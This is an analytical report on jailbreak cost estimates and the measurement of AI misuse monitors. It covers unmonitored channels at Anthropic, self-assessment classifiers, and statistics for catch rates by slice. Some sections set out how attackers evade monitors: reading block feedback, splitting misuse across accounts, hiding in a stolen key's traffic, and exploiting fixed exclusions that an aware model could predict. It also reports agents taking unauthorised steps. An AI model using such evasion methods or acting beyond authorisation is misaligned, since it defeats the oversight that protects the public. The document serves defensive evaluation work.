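These components can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. It had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it worked on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72.

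| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The short early rounds saved money and probably eliminated few good attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first round. The automatic judge is a bigger source of error, because it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample. If it missed the same share of successes for every attack and request, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Hundreds of combinations passed, so the judge probably missed far more successes for some attacks and requests than for others. The table is still likely to undercount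 universal jailbreaks.

The average cost is the amount the team spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found that were universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

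### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of one success

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine someone who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests in total. If $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ the share of combinations that survive the short test, $w$ the share that pass both tests, and $r$ a correction for near-duplicates, the cost is

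$$c\,\big[8 + s(103 - 8)\big]\,\frac{1}{w}\,r.$$

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the short test, 2% pass both tests, and $r$ is 2. On average, the attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination and spends $87.50 in total. If he made all 103 attempts on every combination instead of screening with the short test, he would spend $515.

The correction $r$ is larger when the successful combinations share most of their components, because ten versions of one trick reveal less weakness than ten different tricks. This makes sense in a score of a model's vulnerability but is odd in a forecast of spending, because an attacker who draws combinations at random will, on average, find a success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other.

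By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs from $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology, where the search found none. Cyber is the most expensive of these domains for both models, but by the simple average it is Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. The models ranked in the same order when Timm and colleagues changed their assumptions, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for finding a model's weakest domain.

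For the models and domains in which the search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding one with their method, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200. This lower limit is the same for Claude, GPT and the biology results for Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the test and cannot be used to tell which of these defences is strongest.

### What a price leaves out

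The published prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and chooses attacks at random. Skill greatly reduces the cost. Only 6.3% of the random combinations were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of an expert's. Against Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so a determined specialist could probably do better.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. The test is therefore strong evidence that Claude and GPT can resist attackers who combine known tricks, but weak evidence that they can resist attackers who adapt.

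The number of tries an attacker needs also depends on luck. If 1.8% of random combinations work, an attacker will need 56 tries on average, but one in ten will succeed within about six, and another one in ten will need more than 126. When many people try, the public faces the risk from the luckiest of them. If 100 people each try a single combination, there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds.

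Averages are also misleading when the difficulty of an attack is measured in computation rather than dollars. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that the computation needed to break the same model varies up to about fivefold between harm categories. Larger models took much more computation to attack with methods that use a model's internal gradients, but hardly more with ready-made templates. Attackers will choose the easiest method that works. They can also choose the easiest model to break, so strong safeguards on Claude offer little protection if Grok is easier to break and can give equally good help.

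The largest omission is reuse, because copying a public jailbreak costs almost nothing. The developer then has to learn of the jailbreak and fix it quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report it. Rewards can help. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. It also planned to watch for black-market prices that might tempt people to sell elsewhere. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic also invited reports of jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums.

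To fix a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. In one test, the company trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half of its red-team data and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took under an hour and evaluation took another one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

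Anthropic expected that a public, highly effective universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. For example, if a new jailbreak appeared every 30 days and took three days to fix, one would be available 10% of the time. People who need weeks of help would lose access after each fix, but someone who needs a single answer could wait for the next public jailbreak and use it with almost no effort.

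## Live traffic at Anthropic: an unmonitored channel and misses nobody sees

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on a channel through which tens of thousands of people could talk to its models. A test of the classifiers could have exposed this only if someone had sent the test prompts through that channel. Measuring how many hours or dollars it takes to get past a monitor also assumes that the monitor is running.

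### The contractors' channel

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic first released models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the classifiers checked no traffic from the human-feedback platforms its contractors use. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

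The channel went unmonitored because the contractors' traffic carried a flag, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. Reviewers never received the exchanges, so they could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic eventually noticed, but the missing logs help explain why it took so long.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same platforms and 378 came from red teaming. Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the red teaming. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

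This is reassuring, but the scan was itself a monitor, so it may have missed some harmful conversations. An attacker might also have looked like a red teamer, since asking for dangerous information is part of a red teamer's job. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains no misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be misuse, at 95% confidence.

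Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had not considered the feedback platforms. It also now considers other such gaps more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that these other gaps are the main worry, and thinks that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them without a jailbreak.

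### Coverage

An unmonitored channel is a slice with a catch rate of zero. A monitor's coverage, $k$, is the share of harmful requests that arrive through channels where it runs. If its catch rate there is $c$, the overall catch rate is

$$C_{\text{overall}} = k\,c.$$

Suppose the invented monitor with a catch rate of 96.8% covers 95% of harmful requests. It would then catch 92.0% of all harmful requests. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would catch 95%, while extending the existing monitor to every channel would raise the rate to 96.8%, provided that requests in the newly covered channels are no harder to catch. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more from finding unmonitored channels than from improving the classifier.

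Coverage has to be measured as a share of harmful requests, which may differ greatly from the share of all traffic. Since the scan of the contractors' messages found no clear misuse, $k$ was probably close to 1 during those eleven months, and the gap hardly changed the share of harmful requests that Anthropic's classifiers caught. But if someone had taken a contractor's job in order to build a weapon, the classifiers would have caught none of their requests. According to The Next Web, many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's risk assessment.

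A setting that disables two safeguards at once also undermines the usual reason for having two. Suppose blocking stops 95% of harmful requests, and a later review of the logs finds 80% of the rest. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests escape both. If a flag switches off only blocking for 2% of harmful requests, the share that escapes rises to 1.4%. If the flag also switches off the logs for those requests, the share rises to 3.0%, and the flag accounts for two thirds of the misses.

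A developer can check coverage by sending a known harmful prompt through every channel and seeing whether a flag appears. This test would have missed a different failure on the same platforms, because nobody would have listed a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, among the channels to test. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain such a key. It gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which ran without blocking classifiers for biology. That model was exposed for about two weeks.

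### Random gaps and predictable gaps

Some monitors have partial coverage by design, because reading everything costs too much. Anthropic runs several on its staff's use of AI agents, to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. According to figures thezvi quotes, one monitor reads a random 25% of the potentially impactful steps that the most common coding agents take, and Anthropic samples 0.2% of some other internal traffic.

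Random sampling will probably miss a single bad act, but it can catch repeated ones if the sample is large enough. If a monitor reads a random quarter of all acts and recognises 90% of the bad ones it reads, it has a 22.5% chance of catching any one bad act and a 92% chance of catching at least one of ten. If it reads only 0.2% of acts, the chance of catching at least one of ten falls to 1.8%. An attacker can't predict which acts a random sample will leave unread, but one who knows about a fixed exclusion can use it every time. Anthropic's internal monitors skip steps in which the agent uses no tools, and the company concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. thezvi objects to leaving any area completely unmonitored and would have the monitors check every kind of output at least occasionally.

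Filtering the flags through a second stage reduces the catch rate further. In the same monitoring system, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. The overall catch rate is the sampling rate multiplied by the catch rates of both stages. A developer who publishes only one of these three rates will make the system look better than it is.

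A search for past failures can also miss a channel. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access by mistake, and found three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff found the set while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simpler scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is a useful check, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

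Anthropic has since widened its monitoring of internal agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Even where a monitor runs, the developer can't see what it misses. In October 2026, Anthropic described a new monitor for live traffic that shows how hard these misses are to count. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the method self-assessment. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

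Having just processed the conversation, the model doesn't have to reread it for the assessment. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

To learn the task, Claude first trained on example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote based on Anthropic's full rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format and giving a priority close to the stronger model's. It also rewarded Claude for correctly judging whether there was a violation, what type and subtype it was, and whether the model had refused.

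On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Across four model sizes, the catch rate at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the catch rate for that category hardly fell.

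### Agreement is not a catch rate

The 78% measures how often self-assessment agrees with another monitor, the stronger classifier. That classifier flags some harmless conversations, which self-assessment is right not to flag, and misses some harmful ones.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them plus 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment also flags 780 of those 1,000 flagged conversations, so the published figure would be 78%. If the 780 include all 200 harmless conversations, and self-assessment misses every harmful one the classifier missed, it catches 580 harmful conversations, or 58%. If the 780 are all harmful, and self-assessment also flags the 200 harmful ones the classifier missed, it catches 98%.

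The false positive rate has the same weakness if the team measured it against the same classifier. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would then count as a false alarm. The flags could include many such conversations. If the classifier labels one conversation in 1,000 harmful, then in a million conversations self-assessment would flag 780 that the classifier also labels harmful and 9,990 that it doesn't.

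The separate figure for high-priority conversations is more informative than the 78% alone, because missing a request for a weapon does more damage than missing a request for spam. Together, the two figures also imply that self-assessment matched 76% of the classifier's other flags if a tenth of all its flags were high priority, and 62% if half were.

Breaking results down by severity is also useful because, as with categories of harm, an attacker cannot switch to an easier level and still get the help he wants. He can make the request look minor, though. A model also judges the priority, so a well-disguised request for a weapon might be rated low priority or escape both monitors.

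### Estimating the cases on neither list

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many items both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two monitors run on the same traffic, and staff check every flag by hand. One monitor has found 1,000 truly harmful conversations and the other 900, with 780 on both lists. The second monitor therefore caught 78% of the first one's cases. If the monitors' errors are independent, it also caught about 78% of all the cases, so its 900 are 78% of the total. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimated total is

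$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1000 \times 900}{780} \approx 1154.$$

Together the lists contain $1000 + 900 - 780 = 1120$ different cases, which leaves about 34 on neither list. The estimated catch rates are 87% for the first monitor and 78% for the second.

The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same conversations. This can happen even if neither monitor influences the other, because some conversations are harder for any monitor to catch. In the table, the same two lists contain both plain and disguised requests, and the monitors' errors are independent within each kind.

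| Kind of request | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 930 | 850 | 775 | 1,020 |
| Disguised | 70 | 50 | 5 | 700 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 900 | 780 | 1,154 |

Estimating the two kinds separately gives a total of 1,720 cases, 600 of them on neither list, and lowers the second monitor's estimated catch rate from 78% to 52%. The pooled estimate is so far off because nearly all the cases on both lists are plain requests, which makes the monitors look good at finding every kind of case.

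Splitting the lists helps only if the developer knows which feature to split by and both lists have enough cases. The figure of 700 depends on the lists sharing five cases. With three shared cases it would be 1,167, and with eight, 438. Splitting cannot account for requests that neither monitor ever catches, or requests from a channel where neither runs, because these appear on neither list.

Self-assessment probably misses many of the same things as the classifiers Anthropic might compare it with. As 凤凰网 points out, it learned from a stronger Claude model and will miss what that model fails to understand. If the stronger classifier is the same model or a closely related one, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

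*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes another kind of shared error. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer a harmful request may also get it to judge the conversation harmless. A separate moderation model understands less, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, along with fixed controls that a model cannot get around by arguing.

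A better second list would come from outside the company's models, for example from victims, the police or other firms. If outsiders reported 40 cases of misuse and a monitor had flagged 20 of them, its catch rate for such cases would be roughly 50%, regardless of how much the monitors agreed with one another. The tip about the stolen API key came from such a source. Outside reports are also biased, since they tend to concern misuse with visible victims.

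### What the other monitors had missed

Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, a single API customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment identified a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and AI agents that had taken steps their users had not authorised.

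These discoveries prove that the existing monitors had missed real misuse on a large scale, which a high catch rate on a test set had not ruled out. They don't show how much misuse is still being missed, because a self-assessment finds only the misuse that the assessor can recognise.

The choice between counting conversations and counting customers matters especially when one customer has that many violations. Suppose 99 customers have ten harmful conversations each, of which the monitor catches 95%, and one customer has 100,000, all of which it misses. The monitor catches 0.9% of harmful conversations but detects 99 of 100 harmful customers, so neither figure alone describes the problem. A customer like this can find a gap without looking for one, if his ordinary requests happen to fall into it, and can keep using it until somebody notices.

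### How far real misusers adapt

The best defence of the pooled rate is that most people who misuse a model don't study its monitors. They don't adapt their requests to avoid detection, so the average catch rate on past harmful traffic predicts how many of those requests the monitor will catch. A monitor that stops these people also leaves security teams more of their limited time to investigate the rest.

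Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains mixed evidence on how careful serious criminals are. One operator, suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. But he also exposed the address of his own server, several access tokens and a password for his own network. Someone this careless may not be testing a chatbot's classifiers systematically.

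The report says that sophisticated and persistent attackers continually test Anthropic's safeguards. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware and tried again until none did. The group was evading antivirus products rather than Claude's monitors, but the same method would work against any monitor whose verdicts the attacker could see. Anthropic's investigators conclude that such automation could let attackers get past new detections faster than defenders can build them.

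Anthropic cautions that these cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so they cannot show what share of misusers adapt. The report also covers only the operations that Anthropic found. All but one of the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy the abilities of a model from the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos class. The safeguards may have kept attackers away from that class, attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse.

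Even a small share of adaptive attackers can account for most of the misses. The invented monitor has a pooled catch rate of 96.8% but catches only 25% of attacks in its weakest slice. If 5% of harmful requests come from people who have found that slice, the overall catch rate falls only to 93.2%, so the pooled figure is still a fair guide to how much the monitor catches overall. But their requests make up 55% of the misses. If these people are also the most capable attackers, the pooled rate is least accurate for those who could do the most harm.

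Anthropic's test of self-assessment shows how much feedback helps attackers. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block requests in real time lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which message had caused the block and try something else. If it had stopped 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the rate would have fallen to about 17%. This comparison is rough because the 78% comes from a different set of conversations.

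Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where an attacker can't see the verdict, but this delays any response. Each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags go to the safety team. That is soon enough to interrupt a scam that runs for months, but it would have been too late for one of the intrusions in the September report, in which the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

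### Misuse spread over requests and accounts

Grouping flags by account strengthens a weak signal. With a false positive rate of 1%, an account with 1,000 harmless conversations will get about ten flags, so a single flag means little, but 50 flags would be very unlikely by chance. An attacker can weaken the signal by using more accounts. The table shows this for an attacker who divides 1,000 conversations, 50 of them harmful, evenly among his accounts. It assumes that the monitor catches 78% of harmful conversations and that false alarms are independent.

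| Accounts | Conversations in each | Average flags on each | Average flags on a harmless account of that size | Harmless accounts with as many flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 48.5 | 10 | Almost none |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 18% |

The catch rate per conversation is the same in every row. An attacker who uses one account stands out immediately. With ten, 0.3% of harmless accounts look as suspicious as his, which could mean hundreds of accounts on a large service. With 50, nothing distinguishes his accounts from harmless ones unless the developer can link them by other means, such as a shared payment card.

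False alarms are not really independent, because a firm that tests software for security flaws will trigger many of them. Anthropic can add a note to the self-assessment instruction saying that a customer may look for flaws in a particular system. Claude then stops flagging that work but still flags attacks on other targets, so this exemption is much narrower than the setting that turned off the classifiers and logs for the contractors.

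A stolen API key lets an attacker hide in someone else's traffic. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Flags on the attacker's conversations count towards the victim's total. If the victim has 100,000 harmless conversations a day, about 1,000 of them trigger false alarms, and that number varies by about 30 from day to day. Another 39 flags from 50 harmful conversations would hardly show in the total, although their priority scores and the kind of harm might still reveal the attacker.

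Grouping also requires stored records, but Anthropic's agreements with some business customers prevent it from retaining their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for these customers that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

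## Which slices to report, and how many tests each needs

Face recognition companies had to decide how to report weak slices well before chatbot companies did. They use spoof detectors to catch attackers who wear a mask or hold a photograph of someone else up to the camera. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these detectors, testers calculate the miss rate separately for each type of fake and take the highest.

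### The rule for fake faces

Busch (2014), in *PAD on Smartphones*, explains two terms that the rule needs. Fakes belong to the same species if they share a medium and a production method and differ only in whose features they copy, so printed photographs of ten people are one species. Attack potential is the effort that an attacker spends on preparing and carrying out the attack. If testers make $N_s$ attempts with species $s$ and the detector misses $M_s$ of them, the miss rate for attack potential $A$ is

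$$R_A = \max_{s \in A} \frac{M_s}{N_s}.$$

Adding a thousand easy photographs to the test would lower a pooled miss rate, but it cannot lower $R_A$ if another species is harder to catch. Grouping by effort also separates the results for cheap fakes from those for elaborate ones. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* warns that the numbered levels in vendors' advertising come from a test laboratory, iBeta, not from the standard. iBeta's Level 1 uses cheap materials that anyone can get and Level 2 uses costlier ones, so a pass at Level 1 is no evidence about performance at Level 2.

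Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 detectors from 45 developers for NIST, the US standards institute, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. One part of the test covered evasion, in which someone tries not to be recognised. The table shows the miss rates of two detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine faces. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

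| Type of fake | Images | Missed by kakao-001 | Missed by aware-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (unnamed) | 3,310 | 13% | 51% |
| Type 2 (unnamed) | 105 | 12% | 33% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 57% | 10% |
| Type 4 (unnamed) | 619 | 82% | 76% |
| Type 5 (unnamed) | 256 | 0% | 65% |
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | 1.4% | 51% |
| Type 7 (unnamed) | 4,629 | 14% | 80% |
| Photo on paper or a screen | 1,417 | 1.8% | 8% |
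| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 12% | 31% |
| Type 9 (unnamed) | 6,473 | 10.7% | 34% |
| All images | 19,642 | 13% | 48% |
| Highest row | | 82% | 80% |

The pooled rate of 13% makes kakao-001 look fairly safe, although it missed four out of five fakes of Type 4. But the highest miss rate alone would make the two detectors look equally bad, when kakao-001 did better in eight of the ten rows. (Ngan and colleagues did not group the fakes by attack potential. If Type 4 took much more effort than the others, the standard's rule would separate the detectors better.)

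The rows for photographs also show that a monitor can have a higher miss rate for some attacks within a species than for others. In the ordinary images, the edge of the paper or screen and the person's hands were usually visible. Zooming in until they disappeared raised kakao-001's miss rate from 1.8% to 12%.

### Where prompts differ from masks

Ngan and colleagues call the set of possible fakes open-ended, so even in biometrics no list is complete. But a new mask takes materials, some skill and a person to stand in front of the camera. Changing a prompt takes almost no money or effort, and a single prompt can combine a language, a persona and an encoding. The prompts themselves also have no built-in boundaries between one species and the next. A tester can therefore try most of the known masks that can be made at a given price, but for prompts can report only the highest miss rate among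 the slices on a list, and should publish the list with it.

Biometric testers supplement their lists with a search for fakes that work. The current edition of the ISO/IEC standard (2023) recommends repeated rounds of testing to find them, according to its seller's summary. A companion ISO/IEC standard (2020) has one part on tests, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, and a separate part on vulnerability assessment, in which testers vary the fakes to look for ones that get through. A monitor likewise needs both measured catch rates for known slices and a search for unknown ones.

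A table of slices is valid only for the channels that the testers used. NIST's test didn't include attacks that bypass the camera, in which an attacker feeds a digital image straight into the software. Similarly, Anthropic's contractors reached its models through a channel where the classifiers didn't run.

### Choosing the slices

A developer can divide harmful prompts in many ways, most of them useless. Prompts with an odd number of words are a slice, but there is no reason to expect a monitor to miss them. Four criteria help narrow the choice: an attacker can reach the slice with little effort, the attacker would gain something worthwhile by succeeding there, there is some reason to expect the monitor to be weak there, and the developer could do something about the weakness. The table applies these criteria to slices from earlier examples.

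| Slice | Effort to reach it | Value of success | Reason to expect weakness | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | Paste in some text | High, since the request stays in plain words | Some probes average over all tokens | Score short stretches |
| Low-resource language | Machine translation | Depends on how well the model knows the language | Little training text | More training data, including harmless prompts |
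| ASCII art | A free converter | Depends on whether the model can read it | Most monitors tested missed it | Block the format |
| Professional framing | Some rewriting | High if the request keeps its meaning | Guard models missed most such prompts | Send doubtful cases to a stronger monitor |
| Contractor accounts | Get a job | High | A setting had switched the classifiers off | Test every channel |

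If a disguise ruins the model's answers, as some that Nikolić and colleagues tested did, its slice can be reported later, even if the monitor's catch rate there is very low.

The last criterion helps developers decide what to test first, but it is a poor reason to leave a slice out of a report. A buyer whose customers write in Burmese should know that a monitor works badly in Burmese, even if the developer has no plans to improve it. The buyer can add another monitor or choose a different product.

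For each severe harm, the developer should report separate catch rates by disguise, language, length and channel, because an attacker can change these but not the kind of help he needs. Averaging across harms would hide a disguise that gets past the monitor only on biology questions.

### Listed slices, discovered slices and grids

The simplest method is to list the slices before testing. The developer then can't define them to suit the results, and different monitors can be evaluated with the same test. NIST did this with its nine types of fake. But a fixed list misses any slice its writers didn't think of, such as the patients without a chest drain.

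Slice-discovery algorithms look for groups among the errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, described one for image classifiers. It first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It then sorts the images into groups that are alike both in content and in how the classifier handled them. If $z_i$ is an image's embedding, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's output, the algorithm looks for groups $k$ that make the following quantity large across all images:

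$$\sum_k \pi_k\, P(z_i \mid k)\, P(y_i \mid k)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid k)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of images in group $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and outputs count compared with the content. With $\gamma = 0$, the method would group similar images, including many that the classifier gets right, while with a very large $\gamma$ it would collect the errors regardless of what they have in common. The embedding model places words and images in the same space, so Domino names each group with the phrase closest to it.

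Domino found 36% of 1,235 slices whose locations were already known, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of the test settings. For a monitor, the calculation would be simpler, because every case in a test of misses has the same true label and prompts are already text. But Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, so it cannot show that a monitor has no slices beyond the ones it finds.

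A successor, *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025), relies more on language. It starts with sentences that describe the images, such as those in radiologists' reports, and finds the ones more typical of images the classifier gets right than of images it gets wrong. A language model reads these sentences and proposes features that might explain the difference. The method then checks each proposal by comparing accuracy on images with and without the feature. It did better than earlier methods on six datasets. This approach would suit prompts, because a person can understand and retest a proposal such as "requests that mention a university course". However, it depends on the language model to think of the right explanation.

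Both methods can find only slices that are already in the data. Automated red teaming can produce new cases. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with harm categories along one side and styles of attack along the other, and kept the best attack found so far in each cell. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt from the grid and choose a cell to aim for, with a preference for cells that have weak attacks.
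2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's harm category and attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Send it to the target model, and have a judge compare the answer with the answer that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

The resulting prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time against each model tested. These attacks targeted models rather than monitors, but a developer could adapt the search by counting a prompt as successful only if the answer is harmful and the monitor doesn't flag it.

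Each cell of the grid holds the best prompt from many attempts, so the share of cells with a working attack is not a miss rate. If the search made 200 attempts per cell against a monitor with an independent 1% chance of missing each one, 87% of cells would contain at least one success. A cell with no working attack could mean that the monitor is strong there or that the rewriting model is bad at that style. The grid is most useful for suggesting slices, which the developer can then measure with new prompts.

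Automated attackers have improved a good deal since then. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company was only moderately confident in February 2026 that it could build its automated attack system by January 2027, but it met the goal in October.

### Why fine slicing always finds something

Dividing a test set finely enough will produce a slice with a catch rate of zero, because a single missed prompt can be its own slice. Even in much larger slices, chance can make the catch rate look low. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate is 95% for every kind of harmful prompt. A developer sorts the prompts by five features with four values each, which makes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ slices, and runs ten tests in each. About 12 slices will show a catch rate of 70% or lower, even though the monitor is equally good on all of them.

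Twenty slices are enough to cause trouble. With a true rate of 95% and 40 tests per slice, the chance that a given slice shows 35 catches or fewer, which is 87.5%, is 4.8%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{20} \approx 63\%.$$

On average, the lowest measured catch rate among the 20 slices would be about 88%. A developer who published that as the worst-slice catch rate would understate the true rate by seven points. If the developer then spent a month repairing that slice, its measured rate would probably rise even if the repair hadn't worked.

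### How many tests each slice needs

Suppose a monitor misses none of $n$ independent tests. If its true miss rate were $r$, the chance of this would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

It takes about 300 tests without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate in a slice is under 1%. The calculation is the same as for a search that finds no jailbreak in $T$ hours.

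To make that claim for 20 slices at once, the developer has to allow for 20 chances of being wrong. A simple way to do this is to divide the 5% by 20 and require each slice to pass at 0.25%. Since $\ln 0.0025$ is about twice $\ln 0.05$, each slice then needs about twice as many tests.

| Claim about the miss rate | Tests for one slice | Tests for each of 20 slices | Total for 20 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
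| Under 10% | 29 | 57 | 1,140 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 117 | 2,340 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 597 | 11,940 |

These numbers assume no misses. With one miss, a claim of "under 1%" for a single slice needs 473 tests, and with two it needs 628. A good monitor that misses only 0.1% of prompts has a 74% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss, but almost no chance of getting through all 11,940, in which it would miss about 12. A developer who promises a perfect result in every slice will therefore fail, or be tempted to drop the tests that went wrong. It is better to publish the number of misses and the upper limit on the miss rate for each slice, and to plan for more tests than the minimum.

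Ngan and colleagues' results show that smaller slices give less precise estimates. For kakao-001, the margin of error was 6 points on the 105 images of Type 2 and 1 point on the 4,629 images of Type 7. They estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling the test results, a method that fails when a detector misses nothing. In the impersonation part of the test, one detector missed none of 207 silicone masks, and the published result is 0 ± 0. By the formula above, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%.

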